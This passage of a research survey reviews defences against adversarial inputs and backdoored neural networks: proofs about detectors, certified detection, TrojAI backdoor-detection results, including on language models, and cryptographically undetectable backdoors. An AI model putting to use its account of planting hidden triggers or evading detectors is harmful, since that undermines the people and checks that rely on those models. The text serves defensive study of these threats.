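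Limiting repeated attempts looks more useful. The most successful attack on AdvQDet took up to 22 runs of 700 queries, or 15,400 queries for one image, and the detector flagged about half of them. An operator who suspended accounts after a few alerts would make the attack much harder. If the operator cleared the query history once a day, 22 runs would take about three weeks. Adding random input cropping cut the attack's success rate from 75.5% to 49%, although attackers can recover some of that loss by sending more queries.

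How much it helps to make attacks harder depends on the application. An online service that reads scans can count queries and close accounts. A carmaker can't stop someone from buying a car and experimenting on it in private, and an attack that works on one car will probably work on others with the same software. The attacker then does the extra work only once for a whole fleet. Attacks also take less work when researchers publish their methods, as Tramèr and colleagues did with the code for all their attacks. The measured increases in effort are a reasonable argument for using a detector as one layer of protection against casual attackers, but they are too small to rely on where a single successful attack could kill someone.

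### What a credible evaluation reports

The recommendations from these re-evaluations overlap a good deal. Taken together, they ask the designers of a detector to report:

- the detection rate and the false alarm rate together, including the detection rate at a false alarm rate of 1%
- results against strong attacks designed for this particular detector, with evidence that those attacks can find a planted weakness
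- what the attacker knows, and how many queries and restarts the attacker gets
- results for several values of ε and, where relevant, more than one distance
- results on several realistic collections of data, including classes that look alike
- the code, so that other people can try to break the detector

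## What can be proved about detecting malicious inputs

A proof can cover every alteration within a distance ε, including those nobody has tried, which a test with even the best attack cannot do. The best-known proof about detectors is discouraging, because Tramèr showed that detecting altered inputs is nearly as hard as labelling them correctly. A very good detector is therefore, in a sense, also a very good classifier. Other researchers have proved more encouraging results, but these rely on demanding assumptions or have serious drawbacks.

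### Robust risk with and without rejection

Robust risk is one minus robust accuracy. For an ordinary classifier, this is the share of inputs that have at least one adversarial example within ε. For a detector, it is the share of inputs on which the detector fails Tramèr's criterion. The detector fails on an input x with true label y if

f(x) ≠ y, or f(x′) is a wrong label for some x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

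Tramèr proved that one can turn a detector with robust risk β at distance ε into an ordinary classifier with robust risk of at most β at distance ε/2. The conversion needs no further training data, and the classifier is at least as accurate as the detector on untouched inputs.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Call the input that arrives x̂. The classifier works in three steps:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, output that label.
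2. If it rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and output the label of that input.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

Suppose each input is a single number, with unmodified cats at 0 and unmodified dogs at 10. A detector labels everything from −1 to 1 "cat" and everything from 9 to 11 "dog", and rejects the rest. It is robust at ε = 8, because moving a cat or a dog by up to 8 never produces the wrong label. If an attacker moves a cat to 4, the detector rejects it. The classifier searches all inputs within 4 of that point, from 0 to 8, and gives the right answer because every accepted input in that range is labelled "cat". If the attacker moves the cat to 5, the search runs from 1 to 9 and could return either label. The classifier's guarantee therefore covers only half the distance that the detector's does.

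To prove the general result, suppose that the classifier gives a wrong label to some x̂ within ε/2 of an untouched input x. This can happen in three ways:

- The detector accepted x̂ and gave it the wrong label. Since x̂ is within ε of x, the detector fails on x.
- The detector rejected x̂, and the search found an accepted input x′ with the wrong label. By the triangle inequality, which means that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. The detector again fails on x.
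- The detector rejected everything within ε/2 of x̂, so the classifier guessed. But x is itself within ε/2 of x̂, so the detector rejected an untouched input, which counts as a failure.

The classifier can therefore fail only on inputs where the detector also fails.

The drawback is that no computer could complete the search. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If ε is 8/255, each number can take up to nine values within ε/2, which gives as many as 9^3072 images to check, or about 10^2931. No known shortcut works reliably for deep networks.

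Tramèr points out that error-correcting codes have the same factor of two. Suppose a sender transmits each binary digit three times, so that the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect one or two flipped digits, because turning one valid message into the other takes three flips, but it can correct only one. If it picks the closest valid message, it correctly reads 001 as 000 after one flip, but after two flips it wrongly reads 011 as 111. Untouched images correspond to valid messages, and altered images to corrupted ones.

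### Turning a classifier into a detector

The theorem has a converse. A classifier with robust risk β at ε/2 becomes a detector with robust risk at most β at ε if it rejects every input within ε/2 of a point that it labels differently.

If an attacker moves x to x̂, up to ε away, and the detector accepts x̂ with a wrong label, the classifier must have given that same wrong label to everything within ε/2 of x̂, including a point halfway between x̂ and x. That point is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier was not robust on x. Tramèr states this result for any distance, but the proof needs a halfway point. L2 and L∞ guarantee that one exists, though not every distance does.

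The converse, building a detector from a classifier, lowers accuracy on untouched images. The detector rejects an untouched image if a small change could alter the classifier's answer, so its accuracy on these images falls to the classifier's robust accuracy. If a classifier is right on 94% of untouched images but only 75% under attack, the detector built from it correctly labels only 75% of untouched images.

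A faster, approximate version of this detector uses a certified classifier. Such a classifier comes with a calculation that can sometimes prove that its answer is the same for all inputs within a given distance of the original. The detector rejects the input whenever that proof fails. Wong and Kolter used this idea in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017). Their method is guaranteed to detect every adversarial example within the chosen distance, but it may also flag untouched inputs, because the proof can fail even when the answer is stable.

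### Checking whether a detector's results are plausible

The theorem's main practical use is to check claims about detectors against the better-tested results for classifiers. Tramèr's example is a detector claimed to have 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. If the claim is true, there is a slow classifier with 90% robust accuracy at ε = 4/255. At the time, the best known classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%.

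He applied this check to 14 published detectors. Many papers gave only a false alarm rate and a detection rate, so he calculated a cautious minimum:

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false alarm rate + share of attacks missed + error rate on untouched inputs)

This may count the same image twice, so the papers' real claims could be even stronger. For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claims implied a classifier that was better than the state of the art, usually by a wide margin. These four used methods that came up earlier:

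| Detector | Data and ε | Claimed, with rejection at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance (Lee and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, L∞, 20/255 | At least 81% | 59% |
| Neighbour counts at each layer (Raghuram and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, L2, 4.0 | At least 56% | 10% |
| Feature squeezing (Xu and colleagues) | ImageNet, L2, 1.0 | At least 67% | 54% |
| Scores before and after adding noise (Roth and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | At least 66% | 79% |

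Raghuram and colleagues tested their detector against an adaptive attack that was probably too weak. They also reported good results on handwritten digits with changes of up to 8.9 in L2 distance. Tramèr notes that this is much more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest example of a different digit. An attacker allowed to make changes that large could replace one digit with another, which no detector could be expected to notice.

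Roth and colleagues' detector is one of the two that passed the check, but Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced its robust accuracy to 0% with an adaptive attack. Passing the check is therefore no evidence that a detector works, though the check can still expose implausibly strong claims.

Most of the detectors' designers measured detection of a few fixed attacks. Tramèr treats those measurements as estimates of the worst case, though some designers may not have meant them that way. He chose detectors whose papers reported usable error rates, because a single AUROC can't be converted into robust accuracy.

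### Robust accuracy now

The benchmark has changed since Tramèr's comparison. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 models from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks trained on altered images to make them more robust. The most robust CIFAR-10 model labels 75.28% of images correctly at ε = 8/255 under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. It labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model.

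Under the theorem, detectors tested at 16/255 should be compared with the 75.28% figure. The same model's robust accuracy at 4/255 should lie between 75.28% and 93.6%, since smaller changes can't reduce accuracy more than larger ones. A claim of 90% for a detector at 8/255 would therefore be less surprising now than in 2022, and might not imply a breakthrough.

Models have more room for improvement on harder datasets. In Bunzel's analysis, the average robust accuracy is 32.12% for 38 models on CIFAR-100 with perturbations of up to 8/255, and 46.69% for 30 models on ImageNet with perturbations of up to 4/255. The newest models in the analysis date from 2024, so better ones may exist.

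### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem would be more damaging to detectors if slow classifiers were as hard to build as fast ones. Tramèr suspects they are, because lack of data seems to limit robustness more than lack of computing power does. Training on altered CIFAR-10 images can already give 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but it is difficult to get the same accuracy on new ones. He acknowledges, though, that nobody knows for sure. Researchers have constructed artificial tasks for which learning a fast robust classifier is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions, and the theorem doesn't rule out a fast detector for such tasks.

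Limits that apply even to slow classifiers do carry over to detectors. If no classifier for some task can be both accurate and robust at distance ε, then no detector can be both at distance 2ε. (The paper gives this distance as ε/2, which seems to be a slip, since the theorem doubles the distance.)

The definition of robust risk also places no limit on the attacker's computing power. An image counts as a failure if a harmful alteration exists within ε, even if no attacker could find it in a practical amount of time. A detector could therefore have high robust risk and still stop every realistic attacker. For the detectors broken in recent years, however, researchers did find the harmful inputs. Computational limits can also help attackers, as with backdoors that no efficient test can detect.

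The proof requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and adversarial patches have no obvious one. Researchers usually describe a patch by the number of adjoining pixels it covers. If one patch turns x into x̂ and a second patch in the opposite corner turns x̂ into x′, no single small patch turns x into x′, so the second case of the proof fails. The theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to stickers on road signs or printed commands, which are the attacks most relevant to vehicles.

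### Certified detectors

In *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021) trained a network with an extra "reject" output so that they could prove how it behaves for every change within ε. Their method calculates the range of values each unit could take. Suppose two inputs of 0.5 and 0.3 can each change by up to 0.1, and a unit doubles the first and subtracts the second. The result must lie between 2 × 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.4 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0. Repeating this calculation through the layers gives limits on the final scores. If either the right label or "reject" is certain to outscore each wrong label, no change within ε can produce a wrong answer.

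The guarantee assumes that the attacker stays within the L∞ limit, and its price on CIFAR-10 is very high:

| ε | Error on untouched images | Provable maximum error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 55.6% | 63.63% |
| 16/255 | 66.37% | 67.92% |

The detector provably handles at least 36% of images correctly under any perturbation of up to 8/255. But it gets more than half of images wrong when there is no attack, which is too many for use in a hospital.

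These results fit the theorem well. Tramèr compares the detector's certified accuracy of 37% at a distance of 8/255 with a certified classifier's 39% at 4/255. At double those distances, 16/255 and 8/255, the figures are 32% and 33%. He cautions that the theorem means less for certified systems, because a check given enough computing time could certify any robust classifier.

Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, gave the network several "reject" outputs because one may not capture every kind of altered image. In theory, an extra layer could do the same job with a single "reject" output, but the calculated ranges become looser with each layer, so less can be proved. A small network with ten "reject" outputs and no other changes did worse than the same network with one, because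 several outputs caught the same images. The researchers fixed this by penalising idle outputs during training.

Their best method reduced the error under attack at 8/255 from 63.63% to 60.29%, but slightly raised the error on untouched images, to 56.44%. It isn't clear how much of this improvement is proven, because the paper calls these figures success rates for PGD attacks, yet 63.63% is also the provable error that Sheikholeslami and colleagues had reported.

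### Certified detection of patches

A proof against patch attacks can rely on a limit on patch size instead of a limit on distance. The proof assumes that the attacker may change anything inside one square patch of known maximum size. The detector covers part of the image with a blank square, runs the network, and repeats this until it has covered every place where a patch could be. It accepts the image only if every covered version gets the same label.

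One of the covers must hide the whole patch. With that cover in place, the altered and original images are identical. So if the network labels the original correctly under every cover, it also labels at least that version of the altered image correctly. If all the other versions get the same label, the answer is right. Otherwise, the detector rejects the image. The argument works whatever is printed on the patch, so the detector doesn't need any information about what attacks look like. Li and colleagues' sliding dark square is superficially similar, but it uses average uncertainty and offers no such guarantee.

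This method requires extra computation and causes more false alarms. For a CIFAR-10 image of 32 by 32 pixels and a patch of 5 by 5, covers the same size as the patch would require 784 runs of the network. Covers of 8 by 8 pixels, moved four pixels at a time, reduce this to 49 runs, but each hides more of the image. The detector rejects an untouched image if hiding any one part changes its label, which is likely when the object is small or far away. The proof fails if the attacker uses two separate stickers, or a patch that looks larger than expected because the camera is close to it.

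### Guarantees for arbitrary inputs

The guarantees for certified detectors hold when there is a limit on how far or where an attacker can change an input. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) removed that limit in *Beyond Perturbations*. Their system first trains a classifier h on n labelled examples. An attacker who knows everything about the system can then replace any number of n test inputs with anything. The system receives the whole unlabelled batch before it rejects any inputs.

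The Rejectron algorithm searches for a candidate classifier that agrees with the trained classifier h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs. It rejects every input on which the two disagree, then repeats the search on the remaining inputs until no candidate disagrees with h on more than a small share of the batch. The true labelling rule is one of the possible candidates. If h were wrong on many accepted inputs, the true rule would disagree with it there while matching it on the training examples, so the algorithm could not have stopped. Since Rejectron never rejects a training example, it should rarely reject other inputs from the same source.

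With probability at least 1 − δ, both the share of the batch that the system accepts and mislabels and the share of the original, unaltered inputs that it would reject are at most

ε* = √((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ)

Here ε* is an error rate, not a perturbation size. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible the family of possible classifiers is. It is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. For d = 10 and δ = 1%, the limit is about 17% with 10,000 labelled examples and 2% with a million.

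The guarantee has several conditions. The true labelling rule must belong to a known family with limited VC dimension, and it must not change between training and use. The algorithm also needs a way to find the classifier in that family with the fewest errors on any set of examples. Nobody can guarantee this for deep networks. Large networks also usually have a very high VC dimension. If the VC dimension d were a million, the system would need more than 50 million labelled examples, and as many test inputs, before the formula's bound on the error rate fell below 100%.

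If the best classifier in the family has an error rate of η, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections below a multiple of √η. Even when η is small, the best rate that can be guaranteed may therefore be much higher, since the square root of 1% is 10%.

There is also no fixed limit on how many altered inputs the system rejects, and an attacker who replaces the whole batch may cause it to reject everything. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that some rejections of this kind are unavoidable, and that the system needs access to unlabelled test inputs. An attacker who finds one input that is wrongly accepted can submit it repeatedly, and a detector that applies fixed rules to each input separately will accept it every time. In a batch, the cluster of near-identical inputs stands out. A hospital could check a day's scans overnight in this way, but a car's braking system can't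 wait for a batch.

In a small experiment, the researchers trained a system on lower-case handwritten letters and then mixed in capitals. The system was highly accurate on the letters it accepted, and most of those it rejected were capitals. The researchers warn that rejections could disproportionately affect groups of people who were rare in the training data. In such cases they recommend collecting more diverse data, or sometimes not using machine learning.

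### Can a system learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs?

Rejectron has access to the unfamiliar inputs before it decides which to reject, whereas an out-of-distribution detector usually has to recognise them after training only on familiar ones. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) studies when this is possible, using a standard theory of how many examples a learner needs to come close to the best available rule.

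Fang proved several impossibility theorems about learning to detect unfamiliar inputs. The same training data may be compatible with quite different kinds of unfamiliar input. If some of these look just like familiar inputs, a detector must either miss them or raise false alarms, and the training data aren't enough to determine which is better. Fang also found that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice, and identified practical settings in which learning is possible.

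In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) call the existing theory highly pessimistic, given that OOD detectors work reasonably well in practice. Part of the pessimism comes from requiring uniform learnability, meaning that the same number of training examples must be enough for every case the theory allows. If the number may vary from case to case, several of the negative results become positive, and they give algorithms for the cases where learning is possible. This weaker guarantee is less useful to a manufacturer, who may have no way of knowing in advance how many examples a particular road or hospital requires.

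## Detecting models that were tampered with during training

Unlike an ordinary adversarial example, which exploits a weakness that nobody planted, a backdoor works only because an attacker has prepared the network to respond to a trigger. The trigger can therefore be very simple, such as a sticker on a stop sign.

*BadNets* (2017) was the first work to plant backdoors in image classifiers. One of its case studies used a standard network, with its design unchanged, to find and classify traffic signs in pictures from a car's camera. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, explain that the backdoored networks performed well on test data but could mislabel a stop sign when the trigger was present. The backdoor could also survive retraining for a new task.

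Ordinary tests miss a backdoor because the test images don't contain the trigger. Planting a backdoor may also take very little poisoned data. Reese and colleagues mention successful attacks that poisoned 0.005% of the training data, or 50 examples in a million. An attacker with access to the finished network can instead edit its weights directly.

The trigger can be an ordinary object, such as a red car. The attacker then only has to mislabel some training images that contain one. A detector that searches inputs for signs of alteration would find none, because a photograph of a red car doesn't need to be altered to contain the trigger.

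### Searching the network for a trigger

A buyer can look for a backdoor before using a network. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, tries to reconstruct the trigger. It has three steps, based on the descriptions by Reese and colleagues and in *Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification* (2024):

1. For each label, search for the smallest change that makes the network give that label to every image in a collection.
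2. Compare the sizes of these changes.
3. Calculate an anomaly index, which measures how far a label's change is from the typical size, and treat the network as suspicious if the index is above 2.

Suppose a network has ten labels. For nine of them, making the network assign that label to any image requires changing about 100 pixels, but for the tenth, "speed limit 80", a single 12-pixel square is enough. That square is probably the trigger, or something close to it.

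*Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification* interprets an index above 2 as a 95% chance that the model is an outlier. This is too confident if the buyer compares many labels. If the sizes for a clean ten-label network were independent and normally distributed, there would be about a 21% chance that at least one was more than two standard deviations below the average. Having very few labels is also a problem, because a model that labels scans only "healthy" or "diseased" gives the buyer two sizes to compare, which is too few to say that either is unusual.

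### Checking inputs during use

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) checks each input for a trigger while the network is in use. It blends the input with various other images and measures how much the network's labels vary. A legitimate picture of a stop sign should get a mixture of labels when blended with other pictures. If the picture contains a strong trigger, the label may stay the same whichever picture it is blended with.

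The detector measures variation by entropy. If eight blended versions of an image produce four different labels, twice each, the entropy is 2 bits. If all eight produce the same label, the entropy is 0, and the detector treats the input as malicious.

In STRIP, a stable answer suggests an attack, whereas in feature squeezing and Li and colleagues' sliding dark square, an unstable one does. A system that rejects only unstable answers could therefore accept an input containing a backdoor trigger. STRIP can also miss a trigger that works only on certain kinds of image, because it may not override everything blended with it.

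Other defences try to remove the trigger from the input and then run the network on the result. Reese and colleagues describe NEO, which searches an image for anomalous patterns, such as unusual colours, and reduces their effect. A Boston University team blurred images, because triggers often consist of fine detail. In medicine, these defences risk obscuring a small, unusual patch of a scan that the network may need.

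### The TrojAI tests

The largest tests of backdoor detectors come from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA began in 2020. The test teams, led by the standards institute NIST, built 19,264 networks, about half of them with backdoors. Reese and colleagues' final report gives the results.

For the blind tests, research teams received example networks, then submitted their detectors as self-contained software. NIST ran this software offline on networks the teams had never seen, so nobody could examine a network by hand. Each detector had to output the probability that a given network contained a backdoor.

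NIST first scored these probabilities by cross-entropy, which is −ln(q), where q is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. Lower scores are better. A detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69, and the target in early rounds was 0.345. Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so an answer of 92% scores 0.08 if the network has a backdoor and 2.53 if it doesn't.

Teams therefore spent a lot of effort adjusting their probabilities. In one round, the best cross-entropy, 0.147, came from a detector that output only 0 or 0.92. Its AUROC was 0.958. Another submission had a higher AUROC, 0.992, but a worse cross-entropy, 0.244. The programme later made AUROC its main measure.

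The most successful approach was arguably to search for triggers, as Neural Cleanse does. These are the best results from that approach in some of the rounds:

| Type of network | Date | Networks in the test | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Image classifiers | February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 |
| Text classifiers | March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 |
| Object detectors | August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 |
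| Agents trained by trial and error | July 2023 | 238 | 1.00 |
| Detectors of malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

The perfect score on language models comes from only 12 networks, whose triggers were fixed phrases. The researchers later tried the top four detectors on 12 language models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time, and the worst result was close to guessing. In an October 2024 round with 136 language models, no detector had an AUROC above 0.6. Their cross-entropy scores were above 1.0, which means they did worse on that measure than if they had given every model a 50% chance of tampering.

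The main alternative to searching for triggers was to look for statistical oddities in the weights. This took much less computation but worked less well on large networks, where a backdoor may affect only a tiny share of the weights. Searching for triggers, however, assumes that the trigger is small and consistent.

### New designs and false alarms

Detection also varied with the network's design. The September 2022 round included vision transformers, which were then newer than the convolutional networks that had dominated image recognition. These are the average detection accuracies for the three teams whose results varied most:

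| Team | MobileNet v2 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICSI-2 | 77% | 88% | 83% |
| Perspecta-IUB | 67% | 95% | 77% |
| TrinitySRITrojAI | 84% | 83% | 76% |

Reese and colleagues conclude that newer designs such as vision transformers were harder to classify correctly than ResNet-50. But novelty can't be the whole explanation, because two of the three teams did worst on MobileNet, an older design. The researchers also tried to run detectors from previous rounds on these networks, but a software upgrade had made the two incompatible. That would also be a problem for a carmaker that wanted to use the same detector for years.

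In the same round, average detection accuracy was also lower for networks with fewer than 15 labels (76%) than for those with more (87%). Many medical networks have only a few labels, so results on traffic signs may overstate how well detection works on them.

Detectors often did much worse on networks from other rounds, even when all the networks classified images. They also raised false alarms on clean networks that had learnt shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural trojans" because an attacker may be able to exploit them like planted triggers. Such a false alarm might still be useful to a buyer, since a network that changes its diagnosis because of a mark in the corner of an X-ray is unsafe even if nobody planted the behaviour.

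### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors may not solve the problem completely. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test can find. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

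In their definition, the attacker trains a network h̃ and keeps a secret key. With the key, the attacker can turn any input x into a nearby input x′ such that

h̃(x′) ≠ h̃(x).

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish h̃ from an honestly trained network. The paper proves two versions of undetectability, which differ in what the tester can access.

If the tester can only submit inputs and read the answers, the attacker can hide a backdoor in any network with digital signatures. A digital signature is a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker makes the network check for a signature hidden in the input, for example in the last digits of the loan amount on a bank application, and change its answer if the signature is valid. The tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the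 altered network differs from the original. Seeing some inputs that trigger the backdoor wouldn't help the tester make new ones.

In the stronger version, the tester can see all the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that transforms the input using random numbers and then learns from the result. The attacker draws the random numbers from a subtly different distribution but otherwise follows the method. Telling the two distributions apart would require an efficient solution to Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem as hard as certain lattice problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, based on a different hardness assumption.

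They conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under these assumptions, which goes further than their results for the networks people use. The signature method works on any network, but its guarantee doesn't cover a tester who examines the weights. The stronger guarantee, which does cover such a tester, applies to two simple types of network, and they leave open whether it extends to other popular training methods. The theorem therefore rules out a general test that finds all backdoors efficiently, but it doesn't show that every backdoor in a modern driving network is undetectable.

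The result also affects certification. If an attacker could plant an undetectable backdoor in a training method that always produced perfectly robust networks, the resulting network could look robust in every efficient test but have an adversarial example for every input.

### Backdoors planted through data alone

An attacker who can only poison the labels of training data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that to plant a backdoor this way, the attacker must teach the network a rule for recognising triggers. If 1,000 labelled examples are enough to teach the rule, a defender with 1,000 examples from the same source can learn it by running the same training, so the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

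Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on one secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. Both stayed at chance when the rule was as hard to learn as a cryptographic problem.

This is compatible with the 2022 theorem, because the theorem's attacker changes the network or its random numbers directly. Kaneko's defence is difficult to use in practice because the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger. He suggests getting them from deliberate attempts to attack the system or from analysis after an incident, which for a car could be a crash.

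### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that defenders can sometimes remove a backdoor's effect without detecting the backdoor. Its techniques are inspired by random self-reducibility, which means working out the answer to one question from the answers to other, random questions.

Suppose the true rule is "multiply by 3", but an attacker has made the network give a wrong answer for 7. The user picks a random number, say 20, and asks the network about 20 and 7 + 20 = 27. It answers 60 and 81, and the difference is 21, the correct answer for 7. The user never shows the network the trigger, 7. If the network is wrong on 1% of inputs, and each question looks random on its own, the chance that either answer is wrong is at most 2%. Repeating the process with other random numbers reduces the risk further.

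The method doesn't require access to the weights, but it depends on the structure of the true labels. Multiplication has a simple rule that connects the answers to different questions, whereas recognising a tumour or a pedestrian has no obvious equivalent.

Goldwasser and colleagues considered two simpler remedies in 2022. One is to keep training the network, but they showed that signature-based backdoors can survive this. The other is to add random noise to each input, which can neutralise a backdoor if the user knows how large the attacker's changes can be. However, an attacker who knows about the noise can design the backdoor to withstand it, and too much noise makes the network useless on ordinary inputs.

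TrojAI also tested practical repairs, using a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (reduction in attack success / original attack success) × (accuracy after repair / accuracy before repair)

A repair that cuts the attack's success rate from 100% to 20% and the network's accuracy from 95% to 90% has a fidelity of 0.8 × 0.947, or about 0.76.

A team from SRI compared rejecting suspicious images with correcting the network's activations so that it could still answer. On traffic sign networks with backdoors, the attack succeeded 20% of the time with rejection and 7% with correction, while accuracy on clean images was 84% with rejection and 96% with correction. The team had trained its system on 288 other traffic sign networks, half of them with backdoors, so the system might do worse on an unfamiliar kind of attack.

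Results for language models were poorer. The best fidelity on the leaderboard that Reese and colleagues reproduce was 0.52, only slightly above the 0.45 for NIST's example code. They conclude that completely removing a backdoor without damaging the network remains unsolved.

### Controlling where a network comes from

Provenance controls aim to keep backdoors out by recording and checking where the data and the network came from and who changed them. They don't depend on recognising a trigger, so they can help even against backdoors that no efficient test can find.

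The most rigorous version is verified training, in which the supplier proves to the buyer that it ran an agreed training procedure correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the proof must also cover the random numbers, since their attack changes nothing else. The buyer could supply these numbers, or several servers could generate them together if at least one is honest. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than honest training. Verified training also suits only a supplier that provides computing power. If the buyer relies on the supplier to design the training, there may be no independent procedure to check against.

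Checking a network's publisher and confirming that the file is unchanged can stop simpler attacks. For example, an attacker can download a public network, add a backdoor and upload it under a similar name. A buyer who makes both checks should avoid that copy. These checks won't help if an employee of the publisher planted the backdoor or if the publisher trained the network on poisoned public data. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any one organisation to vet all its outside data and models, and recommend combining provenance checks with testing, input filtering and monitoring.

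Backdoors were also much easier to find when TrojAI's researchers made several networks from one known original, because detectors could look for odd behaviour in the differences from it. This is a strong reason for a carmaker or hospital supplier to keep a trusted copy of the original network and a record of every later change. The comparison can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the original.

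## What detectors change when they are built into a complete system

Studies of complete systems can show whether the network's answers would have been wrong and whether the fallback is any better, which a detection rate alone cannot. But most of these studies concern runtime monitors for ordinary errors, such as those that fog or an unfamiliar runway can cause, so they are only indirect evidence about malicious inputs.

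### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) proposed three measures of a monitor's effect on a system. Safety gain is the amount of hazard the monitor removes, residual hazard is the amount that remains, and availability cost is the amount of useful work the system loses. Calculating them requires two scores for what follows each of the network's answers, S for safety and M for progress with the task:

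safety gain = average of [S(with monitor) − S(without monitor)]

residual hazard = average of [S(perfect network) − S(with monitor)]

availability cost = average of [M(without monitor) − M(with monitor)]

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard the system would have without the monitor.

Engineers can rarely predict all the consequences of a network's answer, so many studies count labelled images instead. This treats every wrong answer as equally dangerous and every rejection as safe. Suppose a network gets 100 of 1,000 images wrong, and a monitor rejects 80 of those along with 90 that the network got right. The safety gain is 0.08, the residual hazard 0.02 and the availability cost 0.09. The monitor catches 80% of errors with a false alarm rate of 10%, but 90 of the 170 answers it rejects are correct.

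Both assumptions can be badly wrong. Guerin and colleagues point out that mistaking a stop sign for a 30 speed limit sign is worse than mistaking a 30 sign for a 20 sign. Their experiments also show that rejections are not always safe.

### From wrong images to accidents

Guerin and colleagues put a pedestrian detector into a car in CARLA, a driving simulator, and had a pedestrian step out from between parked cars. Their monitor triggered an emergency stop if the image lost too much contrast or if an object appeared implausibly suddenly. They ran the scene 53 times with faults such as smoke, sun flare and noise in the camera image, and scored the same monitor in two ways:

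| What they scored | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in each camera frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

Frame by frame, the monitor looks good, since it caught about three quarters of the errors and rejected few correct frames. But it prevented only about four of eight accidents, and the car lost 80% of its driving time because a single alarm ended a run of up to 220 frames. A real car would probably lose less, since it could drive on after a false alarm, whereas the simulated car stopped instantly and never restarted.

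Their drone example is more worrying because false alarms could make the drone less safe. When the drone loses track of its position, a network looks for a landing zone free of roads and buildings. A monitor then re-examines each candidate zone at higher resolution and rejects any that seem unsafe. If it rejects them all, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is.

The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when scored on individual candidate landing zones, but only about a third when scored on where the drone would finally land. A false alarm can eliminate the only safe zone, and in some cases the monitor reduced safety. These results come from 420 aerial images, not from flights, but they show that rejecting an input is not always the cautious choice.

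### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

Detecting that an input is unusual is also different from detecting that the network's answer is wrong. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) examines what would happen if a detector of unusual inputs were perfect.

One example is a network that labels 93.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly and 80.4% of brightened ones. Given 100 of each, it would make about 6 errors on the ordinary images and 20 on the brightened ones. A perfect detector of brightening would reject all 100 brightened images, which would remove 20 of the 26 errors but leave the 6 errors on ordinary images and discard 80 correct answers.

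The researchers simulated perfect detectors for 27 sets of unusual images and two networks. Some sets contained only objects for which the network had no label, so every rejection was justified. Even on these sets, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also made mistakes on ordinary images. The results were worse for changed conditions, such as blur, and for three standard attacks.

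Even a perfect tampering detector would accept every unaltered image that the network misclassifies, and would reject altered images that the network could still classify correctly.

Guérin and colleagues therefore recommend judging monitors by how many wrong answers they catch, whatever the cause. This changed which of six existing monitors looked best. They also suggest building a monitor only from training images that the network labels correctly. For one simple monitor, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, a small improvement that takes almost no extra work.

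### Three monitors for finding a runway

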